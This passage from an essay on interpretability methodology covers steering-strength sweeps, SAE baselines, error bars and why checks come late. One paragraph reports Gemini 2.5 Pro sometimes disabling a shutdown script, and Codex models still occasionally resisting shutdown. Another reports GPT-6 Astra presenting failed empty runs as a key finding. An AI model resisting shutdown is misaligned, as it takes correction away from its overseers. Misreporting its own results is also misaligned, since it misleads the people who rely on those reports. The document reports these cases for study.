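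The result also depends on which outcome is measured. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in Pythia models, rotating activations raised the prediction loss up to 43 times as much as rescaling them by a comparable amount, but rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement.

Two posts from 2026 use full curves to look for features, and they seem at first to disagree about SAEs. Both rely on the idea that a network using superposition has to suppress small amounts of interference, so it should react sooner to a push along a real feature than to a push in a random direction. *Finding features in transformers* tested this in three models. Pushes along directions computed from contrasting texts, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same sentences, left the plateau early. In most cases, SAE directions behaved like random ones. The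 post treats this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features a model computes with.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* instead asks whether a model is more sensitive to two directions separately than to a mixture of them. For each pair, the researchers measured how far they had to push along each direction, and along various mixtures, to leave the plateau. They rescaled the two directions so that each left the plateau at 1, then fitted the exponent p in:

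aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the amounts of each direction in a mixture that just leaves the plateau. If p is 2, only the total length of the push matters. A higher p means mixtures need a longer push. The average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for SAE directions (95% interval 2.14 to 2.47), and 2.03 for random directions.

SAE directions did differ from random ones here, but only slightly. With p = 2.28, an equal mixture needs a push only about 4% longer than either direction alone. The two posts also used different latents and measured different things, so both results can be right. An SAE direction may need about as large a push as a random one and still have slightly more effect than a mixture. The researchers caution that a high p is not enough to identify a feature, because the directions they found by searching for the highest p did not otherwise behave like features.

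### Steering strength

A researcher steering a model must choose α, the multiple of the direction to add to the activations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows mathematically why a larger α can produce less of the desired effect. In its simplified model, each token's score rises at its own constant rate as α grows. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token gains probability only while its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average, which moves towards the rate of the fastest-rising tokens.

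The table shows this for three invented tokens whose scores rise by 0, 1 and 2 for each unit of α.

| α | "the" | "glad" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The probability of "glad" peaks at α = 2.25 and then falls, even though steering keeps raising the token's score. By α = 5 the model outputs little except "joy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens have such a peak and that its position depends on the text, so one steering strength can't be ideal for every prompt. Their theory treats a concept as a fixed set of words, which describes something like honesty poorly, but experiments on more abstract traits have produced similar curves.

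Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20 and used GPT-4.1 to rate the answers. As the coefficient increased, the target trait strengthened, peaked at low to moderate values and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

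Their results also show that the way one summarizes a curve can change whether personas or personality traits seem easier to steer. In the sweep, personas such as pirates and vegans reached higher peaks than personality traits. But in the paper's comparison of average scores with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorted three models' answers into understeered, successful and oversteered, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. As steering strength increased, success rose and then fell for every model and method. The useful range of strengths varied substantially between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. It also varies between models. For one steering method, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) recommends strengths of 3–4 for Mistral-7B and 20–23 for Falcon-7B. It also found that settings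 that made answers more truthful could lower their scores on a test of general helpfulness.

In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), by contrast, accuracy changed smoothly with steering strength, and a broad range of strengths beat no steering. *PoolBench* (2026) found curves of several shapes. As strength increased, the effect of steering kept growing for narrative style, levelled off early for bureaucratic style, and rose and fell erratically for numerical precision. Because of erratic curves like the last, the benchmark does not use steering as a main score for ranking methods.

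These studies describe the shapes of curves but don't count how often testing a single strength gives a misleading result. Anyone with a sweep of two methods could measure this by finding the share of strengths at which the methods rank differently than they do when each is at its best usable strength. The risk of testing one strength is clearest when a paper draws a negative conclusion. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe losses of coherence and accuracy from steering with SAE latents, but tested only one strength. It acknowledges that a weaker setting might have changed the behaviour with smaller losses.

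A single summary number can hide the shape of the curve even after a full sweep. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line through the effects at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and reports its slope. This works if the response is nearly straight over that range. But if strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produced effects of 10, 50, 80, 50 and 10, the fitted slope would be zero, the same as if steering had no effect.

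Pharmacologists distinguish between a drug's potency, which is how small a dose it needs, and its efficacy, which is the largest effect it can have. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that a single ratio of effects can't separate the two. Suppose that the effect of dose d is:

effect = maximum × d ÷ (d + h)

Here h is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. A method with a maximum of 80 and h = 3 has an effect of 20 at dose 1, and so does a method with a maximum of 40 and h = 1. At dose 9 their effects are 60 and 36.

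### Choosing the range

The curve should start at zero and continue until the output is clearly broken. Negative strengths are useful too, because reversing a direction that represents a trait should usually weaken that trait. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that at very large strengths, normalization inside a transformer makes the output nearly the same for every prompt. *APEX* (2026) found that the output of image classifiers under heavy noise stops depending on the input in the same way. Points beyond this limit provide little information about the concept, so few are needed.

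A steering coefficient of 8 may be tiny in one layer and enormous in another, so other researchers can interpret strength more easily if it is given as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. *Genesis Steering* (2026) rescales its strengths by the ratio of typical activation lengths at two layers and reports the strength it actually applied. Adding a random vector of the same length, preferably drawn to match the covariance of real activations, shows how much of the effect any vector of that length would have had.

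A first sweep can double the strength at each step to find where the response begins and where the output breaks down. A second sweep can place most of its points between those two strengths. If concepts differ widely in sensitivity, the researcher should find this range for each one. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does so because using the same strength for every latent had too little effect with some and produced gibberish with others.

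Bas and Novak found that steering directions computed from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those computed from more examples tolerated stronger steering. Comparing the two at one coefficient could therefore favour either, so it is fairer to tune the strength separately for each, as *AxBench* did for each concept. The strength chosen need not be the most effective one. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) sometimes rejected that setting because of its side effects.

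Side effects should be plotted against the same doses as the intended effect. *Genesis Steering* lists the success rate at every dose with its standard error, next to the shares of degenerate and off-topic answers. Answers that a grader can't read should have their own curve, since leaving them out may make strong steering look better than it is. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tried to induce gratitude in simulated people. The strongest dose worked better than a written prompt, but only 72% of the outputs at that dose were usable.

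### Repeats and error bars

For a success rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At 50% success on 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Many apparent peaks are smaller than that. The study of resistance to steering looked for answers in which Llama-3.3-70B noticed that it had gone off topic and corrected itself. The rate peaked at 1.0%, which is only two of the roughly 226 answers at that strength. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. At another strength, 83% of the answers that started over also improved, but at most about six answers started over, so the figure probably means five out of six.

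Comparing two methods on the same prompts gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate averages. Suppose each method's effect has a standard deviation of 20 across prompts, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the difference is then 20 × √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 8.9. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.9, compared with 2.8 if each method had been tested on separate prompts. Error bars around each curve would hide this advantage. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* leaves them off one of its plots for this reason and gives an interval for the difference instead.

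The random starting values of an SAE, set by a number called the seed, affect which latents it learns. Testing one SAE on more prompts doesn't measure this effect. To measure it, researchers train SAEs with different seeds, match each latent in one with the most similar latent in another, and average the cosine similarities. Even random dictionaries average well above zero, because the best match among thousands of random directions is always somewhat similar, so this score also needs a null baseline.

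*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* drew both curves during training, for a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data). Agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, where random dictionaries would score about 0.30. Someone who stopped training when the reconstruction curve flattened would have had an SAE whose latents depended largely on the random seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also found SAEs that seemed fully trained, judging by reconstruction, while their agreement was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

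Five seeds give ten pairs of SAEs to compare, but one unusual SAE affects four of those pairs. Treating the ten similarities as independent therefore makes the error bars too narrow. A simple remedy is to leave out one SAE at a time and see how much the average changes.

### Curves that are still hard to find

In 2024, Gao and colleagues explained the weakness of loss recovered, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the version based on zeros as one of its three main measures, and *SAEBench* still includes it. This version is acceptable for ranking SAEs at the same layer of the same model, because every SAE is measured against the same reference. Comparing models or layers requires the original loss and the loss with the SAE, which adds only two numbers to report. Converting those losses to compute is harder because it requires smaller models trained in the same way. Families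 such as Pythia already include such models, but for many commercial models only the developer has them.

Curves of loss against the number of SAEs are also scarce, as are curves of agreement between seeds against training time. The second kind takes a lot of compute because every seed needs its own long training run. Sweeps of steering strength have become common, but many report only the average over prompts. That average can rise smoothly while steering pushes a sizeable minority of prompts the wrong way, so the share of such prompts at each strength should be plotted too.

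## Why these measurements come late

Most of the checks that changed researchers' minds about interpretability methods needed little computation and no new mathematics, yet they came months or years after the methods. Researchers have suggested several reasons. New methods earn more credit than checks, and people examine welcome results less closely. Researchers cannot know what to measure until they have the relevant concept. Sometimes the result already exists, but the people who need it have not read it. In other cases, the check can reasonably wait.

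### Thirteen delays

The table gives the approximate time from each method to its check, or from the model to the check in the two GPT-2 rows. Korznikov and colleagues report that each training run of their partly frozen SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU. For the other checks, the last column describes the work involved.

| Method or model | Check | Delay | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, 2009 | Ordinary photographs as a baseline, 2021 | 12 years | An experiment with human participants |
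| Guided Backpropagation, 2014 | Random weights, 2018 | 4 years | Redrawing the maps |
| Linear probes, 2016 | Untrained networks, 2018 | 2 years | Retraining small classifiers |
| Linear probes, 2016 | A random label for each word, 2019 | 3 years | Retraining small classifiers |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Catalogue of histograms, norms and singular values, 2023 | 4 years | Running the model on some texts |
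| GPT-2's vocabulary, 2019 | Tokens nearest the centre, 2023 | 4 years | Sorting a list of distances |
| Cosine similarity in GPT-2, 2019 | Outlier coordinates in similar models, 2020 | 1 year | Averaging each coordinate |
| Toy model of superposition, 2022 | Interference in a trained transformer, 2026 | 4 years | Evaluating millions of virtual weights |
| Neuron descriptions by GPT-4, 2023 | Deliberately wrong descriptions, 2025 | 2 years | Rescoring with altered labels |
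| SAEs on language models, October 2023 | Untrained networks of ordinary size, January 2025 | 15 months | Training new SAEs |
| SAEs on language models, October 2023 | Plain probes on many tasks, early 2025 | 16 months | Logistic regression |
| SAEs on language models, October 2023 | Partly frozen SAEs, 2026 | Over 2 years | 12 GPU-hours per SAE |
| Random-error test of SAEs, March 2024 | Noise matched to real activations, 2024 | Under a year | Drawing different random vectors |

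Compute requirements explain few of these delays. Anyone with GPT-2's embedding matrix could have sorted its tokens by distance from the centre in seconds, but nobody published the list for four years. The partly frozen SAEs took days of GPU time and still appeared sooner. Interference in trained transformers is an exception, because measuring it still takes too much compute for large models.

The length of a delay also depends on when you start counting. In 2009, researchers were already generating images to excite a chosen unit, but feature visualization became popular only in the late 2010s. Counted from then, the delay before Borowski's experiment was about three or four years.

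We can't tell from these cases how long it usually takes before someone runs a check, because the cases are famous for the surprise the check caused. Checks that are run early attract less notice. For example, Bricken and colleagues ran their SAE on a one-layer model with shuffled weights in the same 2023 article that made SAEs popular, and Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their deception probes with text monitors in the paper that introduced the probes.

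The delays seem to be getting shorter, from 12 years for feature visualization to little more than one year for some of the SAE checks. Part of this trend is an artefact, because a delay can be recorded only after someone has made the check. In December 2026, a method from October 2023 can't have a recorded delay of much more than three years. If someone first makes an important SAE check in 2031, the table will gain a delay of about eight years.

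### Credit for new methods

Machine learning conferences publish new methods that beat old ones. A researcher who spends a month on a simple baseline has little to add to the paper if the new method holds up, and may have no paper if it fails. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described such incentives in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), and also blamed the field's rapid growth, which had left it short of experienced reviewers. *Winner's Curse?* (2018), by D. Sculley and colleagues, collects cases in which a new method's advantage shrank or vanished after someone tuned the older methods properly.

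Meike Nauta and colleagues later reviewed more than 300 papers from major conferences, each of which introduced a method for explaining AI models. About one in three tested their method only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked right.

Biology has a similar problem. A 2026 conference paper on models of the genome, also titled *Position*, reports that the vast majority of studies apply a single explanation method and describe only isolated successes. In its tests on models that predict where transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to DNA, several methods often contradicted each other about the same prediction, missed known binding patterns, and did not reflect how the model had reached its decision. The paper proposes evaluating explanations more like drugs, with planned trials and a duty to report harmful outcomes.

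These counts show that weak evaluation is common, but they don't show why. Researchers may be rewarded for the wrong things, may be overconfident, or may never have heard of the better tests.

Checks can also bring plenty of credit, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Hewitt and Liang's paper on control tasks was a runner-up for best paper at its conference, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* became one of the best-known papers in its field, and Heap and colleagues presented their work on untrained networks at a leading conference. All three tested methods that many people already used. Almost nobody would have been interested in a failed check of an obscure method, so an ambitious researcher does better to wait until a method is famous.

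Rewards may therefore delay checks more than they prevent them. If so, the timing of a check should depend more on when a method became popular than on when it was invented. Feature visualization fits this pattern, and so do SAEs, which few people used on language models before October 2023. GPT-2 does not fit it. The model was famous within days of its announcement, but the catalogue of its activations and weights took four years to appear.

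Rewards also affect which checks get published. A baseline comparison that supports a popular method is less newsworthy than one that casts doubt on it, so someone who reads only published checks will probably think that methods fail more often than they do.

### Welcome results

Suppose 100 new methods are exactly as good as an old one. Mistakes in the code or the comparison make 20 of them look better and 20 look worse. If the researchers look for mistakes only when a result disappoints them, they will correct the 20 bad results and publish the 20 good ones. Readers will then see 20 methods that seem better than the old one and none that seem worse, although nobody has been dishonest.

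Kantamneni and colleagues described something like this in their work on SAE probes. Several times they were "initially tricked by promising results", and each time the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They admitted that they had really wanted SAEs to win. In one such case, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, and the paper would have been more exciting if they had stopped at the first figure.

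Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, put much of the blame on intuition that nobody has verified. They illustrate it with the Gaussian distribution. In one dimension, most points lie near the centre, and it is natural to imagine a cloud that is densest in the middle in any number of dimensions. But the distance of a typical point from the centre grows as the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread of those distances stays almost constant:

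distance ≈ √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7

Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In that many dimensions, nearly every point drawn from a standard Gaussian lies between 62 and 66 units from the centre, so the points form a thin, hollow shell. A researcher who pictures a solid ball will misjudge which activations are unusual and see no need to plot their lengths.

Leavitt and Morcos say that pictures make the problem worse, because a vivid image gives people a sense of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. They describe a neuron that responds to random static. A method that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it. Saliency maps can also mislead. Gradients tend to emphasize edges, which people readily notice, so the maps look sensible even when they contain little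 information about the model.

Researchers were also slow to test whether saliency maps help people understand a model's decisions, which was the maps' claimed purpose. In a 2017 experiment, people saw maps for a model that answered questions about pictures, and the maps did not help them predict its answers. A 2020 experiment with another model found only a weak benefit. By then, researchers had applied saliency methods to medical images.

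Wishful thinking is a good explanation for missing baselines, because a baseline can undermine a result that somebody wants, but it doesn't explain missing descriptions well. For example, no one's reputation depended on whether GPT-2's activations were Gaussian. It also doesn't explain why checks that would have helped a fashionable method have come late. Jørgensen and Hansen published their steering test with better-matched latents more than a year after *AxBench*, although SAE supporters had good reason to want one sooner.

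### Knowing what to look for

Researchers could make countless plots of a large model, and most would be useless. In his classic essay *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science* (1961), Thomas Kuhn argued that measurement in physics was usually productive only after qualitative work and theory had shown which quantities mattered, and that scientists rarely found laws by collecting numbers first.

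The history of very large activations partly supports this. Without the idea that models treat the first token specially, a researcher has little reason to plot that token separately. Researchers gave the large values several names because they did not know they were looking at related things. Conjecture's plot of these values by depth remained a curiosity until Sun, Canziani and colleagues explained the mechanism in 2026.

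Some measurements can't be made yet because no one has defined what to measure. Nobody can count a language model's features without a rule for when two similar directions are the same feature. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes the same problem with circuits. The essay started as an attempt to explain how circuits might compete and survive during training, but CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that the real source of confusion was the supposed details, such as where one circuit ends and the next begins, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

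Kuhn's argument explains some of the missing plots in interpretability, but hardly any of the missing baselines. A few of the most useful checks needed no theory. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by listing the tokens nearest the centre of the embedding space. Random weights, shuffled labels and logistic regression were all familiar long before SAEs.

A concept can also stop people from making a measurement. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such neurons as evidence that networks combine unrelated features in single neurons. If that is right, examining neurons one at a time is a waste of time, and it makes sense to train something like an SAE to separate the features.

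Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. Cammarata blames flaws in InceptionV1's design, which weak tools made look worse. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a person's judgment that a neuron is easy to interpret should be compared with a null baseline, just as an SAE score should. The hypothesis is also consistent with the toy model results, since superposition did occur in those models. But researchers could always have looked at the neurons of a newer network. If the hypothesis holds, they put off looking for years because they thought they knew what they would see.

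### Results that others had already published

A random-weight control was available for saliency maps and for probes in 2018, five years before SAEs became popular. No one published one for SAEs on models of ordinary size until 2025, seven years after the check was invented.

Different vocabularies helped keep the literatures apart, because someone who searched for one group's terms could easily miss work that used another's. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues were already writing about "entangled" representations in neural networks, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. A 2016 paper on word vectors described words with several meanings as "polysemous" and their vectors as superpositions. When safety researchers took up a similar problem in neurons around 2020, they spoke of "polysemanticity" and "superposition" and at first said little about the work on entanglement.

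Researchers' reading habits also contributed to the delay. Critics within AI safety have complained that the field's researchers advise beginners to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue that the name "mechanistic interpretability" has come to identify a community as well as a kind of research. Conjecture's catalogue is a small example of the effect of these habits, since its researchers had missed the compression paper that already described the outliers.

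Better reading of the literature would have helped less with SAEs, because researchers already knew the relevant methods. Bricken and colleagues ran a random-weight control on their small model, and everyone who trained an SAE knew about logistic regression. They did not apply these methods at the scale or on the tasks where they later mattered. Some researchers also think that reinventing or reframing old ideas is valuable in itself, but that does not justify leaving out a control that already exists.

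### When a check can wait

Early in a project, a researcher may learn more from looking closely at examples than from any score. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defended this approach in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argued that a rich observation can be strong evidence when its structure is unlikely to arise by chance, and that a summary statistic can hide what matters when nobody yet understands what it summarizes.

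SAEs trained on random networks give some support to their view. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed a difference between trained and shuffled networks by reading latents. When Heap and colleagues tested bigger models two years later, average scores largely failed to show this difference, and they had to measure the entropy of each latent to see it.

Reading can also fail, as it did with the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, where people see in the inkblots what they bring to them. They also warn that inspection doesn't scale, because nobody can look at enough networks, inputs and settings to confirm a general claim. They advise using intuition to form a hypothesis and then testing it in a way that could prove it wrong.

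A rough calculation helps to decide when a check can wait. Suppose that it takes two days, that the project will take 130 working days, and that a bad result would make the researcher drop the project at the start. Then the check is worth making if:

P(bad result) × P(dropping the project after a bad result) × 130 > 2

The product of the two probabilities only has to exceed about 1.5% for a check to be worth doing first. By this standard, most of the low-effort checks in the table should have come first.

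But the second probability can be very small. In late 2023, SAE researchers could have blamed a poor comparison with logistic regression on the small size of their SAEs. If a bad result had a 30% chance of occurring and a 5% chance of changing anyone's plans, the check would save 0.30 × 0.05 × 130 = 1.95 days on average, slightly less than the two days it takes. The calculation includes only the researcher's own time, though. Other teams and anyone relying on SAEs for safety would also have benefited from the result.

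### The pragmatic rules and their critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted rules that require some checks early in a project. Each project needs a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team then tries the methods that take the least effort first. A project that starts from curiosity gets a fixed period, ideally two weeks, after which it has to produce something testable. A correct prediction about the effect of an intervention is enough. The team recommends extending the period at most once.

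The team does not accept evidence phrased only in interpretability terms. It gives little weight to a latent that seems, from the texts that activate it, to represent a model's awareness of being tested. It gives more weight to evidence that a vector made from test-like prompts changes the model's behaviour.

The team applied these rules when Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning first, because that was the cheapest method available, and saw that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. They never needed to look at an activation. (Later work by another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models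 still occasionally resisted.)

Google DeepMind says the rules are partly a defence against a strong bias it sees among interpretability researchers, "including ourselves", towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. This explanation doesn't depend on career rewards, since a researcher with a permanent job and no need to publish could still find an SAE more fun than a difference in means.

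Simple-method baselines do well under these rules because they become the first step of every project, but descriptive statistics do worse. The team is sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, and it holds projects on toy models or GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because the results may not carry over to frontier models. Conjecture's catalogue of GPT-2 had no proxy task and would have been hard to justify.

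It is unclear how much the field would have lost. Practical problems led other groups to the outliers, attention sinks and high-norm tokens. Conjecture's plots, made out of curiosity, were correct but influenced later work less.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from some of the same history. Potts credits sustained study of attention, including outlier values and sinks, with many improvements to models. Much of that study was informal and relied on intuition. Potts wants the field to stay creative and chaotic, but also to analyse things people care about and produce more improvements. The two accounts are compatible, because researchers with a practical problem often solved it by exploring freely.

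Some readers of the DeepMind post objected more strongly. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away from that work. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. It still expects the field to do too much undirected work, because many researchers enjoy that kind most.

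The DeepMind post itself describes a team at Anthropic that works differently. Jack Lindsey's group finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful while searching for one. In one project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character was, without a definite goal. They eventually noticed that the character seemed to correspond to a descriptive statistic, the first principal component, which is the direction along which their data varied most. A two-week limit might have ended the project before anyone looked at that component. The post attributes the group's success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to find.

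Another objection is that work judged by one standard can displace work judged by another. Suppose a method that uses a model's activations explains how the model represents deception but detects lies slightly less well than a prompt. A team that keeps only methods that improve detection will drop it and lose the explanation. DeepMind's rules allow such work, since a proxy task can test understanding, for example when researchers have to uncover a hidden goal. Whether teams pursue it depends on which tasks they choose.

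Hilton (2026) argues in *AlgZoo* that people who want to reverse-engineer networks completely have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, has published networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Experiments on such networks take almost no compute, so expense can't explain why researchers have neglected them.

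### Neglected genes and mere description

Other sciences also leave obvious things unmeasured, sometimes for decades. Biomedical research, for example, concentrates on a minority of human genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Thomas Stoeger and colleagues found that they could predict how many papers a gene would get, and when the first would appear, from a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties and from what was known about related genes in laboratory organisms. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study. Scientists had started with the convenient genes and kept studying them, because earlier papers on a gene provide tools and questions for later ones.

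GPT-2 may have played a similar role in interpretability. It was public, small and familiar, so researchers kept returning to it, but no one catalogued its raw numbers until 2023. Its popularity led to more work of the same kinds, which is roughly what Stoeger and colleagues found for genes.

Political science offers a closer parallel to the missing histograms. In *Mere Description* (2012), John Gerring argued that political scientists had come to regard description as less important than causal explanation. In his view, they often described things only to support a causal claim, and so described them less carefully. An interpretability researcher who plots activations only to justify the next method is in a similar position.

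Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that organizations outside science want but that scientists leave unfunded or ignore. The classic examples involve groups such as residents who want the pollution near their homes measured. These cases show that the people who need a measurement often have no say in whether anyone makes it. A company that buys an interpretability monitor, or a regulator that relies on one, would benefit more from a null baseline than the developer would, but until recently interpretability had few such users.

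None of these comparisons gives an expected delay for a neural network check. They do count against explanations specific to machine learning, such as the pace of its conferences, because biologists and political scientists publish more slowly and have similar gaps.

### What AI agents change

If researchers skip checks because of the work involved, AI agents should solve the problem. An agent can rerun an SAE on a randomized network overnight, or plot a histogram for every coordinate during a lunch break.

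Tests at the research organization Epoch AI suggest that the plotting, at least, already takes little effort. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly and graded the results by the same standards. They removed one basic task, making charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The models generally did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needed judgment. The best two met 65% of the criteria on average, and an employee would have had to revise any work that scored below 100%.

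In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra skipped a basic check. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the empty answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Spending a few minutes reading some of those answers, or plotting the success rate at several token limits, would probably have exposed the mistake.

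Newer models have not removed the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with these habits will be as uncritical of its own favorable results as a human researcher, and it can produce many more of them.

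Most of the checks in the table already took little effort, so reducing that effort removes only a small obstacle. The larger effect may come from checks that researchers can specify once and apply everywhere. A laboratory could instruct its agents to run a randomized network and a plain probe alongside every SAE experiment, so that nobody has to decide each time whether the check is worthwhile. The delays for methods published from 2026 onwards will help test whether effort was the main obstacle. If it was, null and simple-method baselines should now appear within weeks of a method's publication, or in the same paper.

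Changes in what laboratories pay for may matter more. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks completely. The team now focuses more on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

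These priorities should make some checks harder to skip, because the demand for them comes from people other than the method's inventor. Developers of a monitor that reads activations have to show that it improves on one that reads text (a simple-method baseline), and its users need to know how many false alarms it raises at each threshold (a standard curve). Investigators studying why a model attacked a real computer system have to convince people outside the company, who may ask whether the same method would have found an apparent cause in a model that did nothing wrong (a null baseline).

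The future of descriptive statistics is less certain. Lindsey keeps basic science on the team's list, as research on how models think and generalize. But a catalogue of raw numbers is hard to justify on an 18-month horizon, since the central puzzle in Conjecture's catalogue took three years to solve. Agents that can plot everything with almost no effort may be the most likely to make such catalogues.

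## How to find a measurement nobody has made

A missing measurement leaves no paper behind, so a researcher has to work out from the existing papers what they lack. The search has six steps:

1. Take a claim and list every quantity it assumes.
2. For each published number, ask about its scale, null baseline, simple-method baseline, test against ground truth and curve.
3. Search for the missing quantity under the names other fields use, including in appendices, code and forum comments.
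4. Write down the result each rival view predicts.
5. Rank the candidates by how many claims depend on the answer, how uncertain it is and what it costs.
6. Run the smallest useful version and publish the data and code.

All six use the same example, the question of how far a language model's weights move from their random starting values during training. This question came from the 2023 catalogue of GPT-2's raw numbers. GPT-2's weights looked Gaussian, like those of an untrained network, and one explanation was that training had not moved them very far. That would mean good solutions lie close to random starting points. The researchers suggested measuring the movement in models whose starting weights are known.

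### List what the claim assumes

The claim that the weights look Gaussian because they barely moved assumes that they started out Gaussian, that they still are, and that the distance between start and finish is small. It also assumes that a histogram would reveal a large movement, but two hypothetical cases show that this is false.

A histogram of the weights is a poor guide to how far training has moved them. If training replaces every weight with a new random draw from the same distribution, the histogram stays the same even though every weight has moved. If training instead leaves 99.9% of the weights alone and sets the rest to ten standard deviations above or below zero, the kurtosis jumps from 3 to about 11, although the matrix has moved by only about a third of its original norm.

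Conjecture relied on this assumption again in the sequel to its catalogue, where it inferred from heavy tails that the weights must have moved a long way. Its own plots give reason to doubt such inferences, because the attention output matrices stayed nearly Gaussian throughout training while their distance from their starting values rose quickly and then slowly declined.

Lists of open problems are a good place to find claims. The most comprehensive is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Its entries are topics, so the researcher still has to turn them into quantities. One problem it lists is that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. To measure how much this matters in practice, a researcher could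 take a hundred properties that probes detect easily and count how many affect the model's output.

### Question each number

For weights W₀ before training and W_T after it, the natural measure is:

relative distance = ‖W_T − W₀‖ ÷ ‖W₀‖

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Dividing by ‖W₀‖ accounts for the matrix's size, since a raw distance of 40 could be enormous for a small matrix and negligible for a large one. Conjecture's sequel plotted raw distances, without this division.

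Comparing two unrelated sets of starting weights gives a null baseline. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared such sets for Pythia-160M in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a study of how models pick up each other's preferences from unrelated data. They found a relative distance of about √2, or 1.41. This is expected because two random vectors with millions of entries are almost perpendicular and, in this case, equally long.

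Training usually changes the length of the weights, though. If r is the ratio ‖W_T‖ ÷ ‖W₀‖ and c is the cosine similarity between W_T and W₀, then:

relative distance = √(1 + r² − 2rc)

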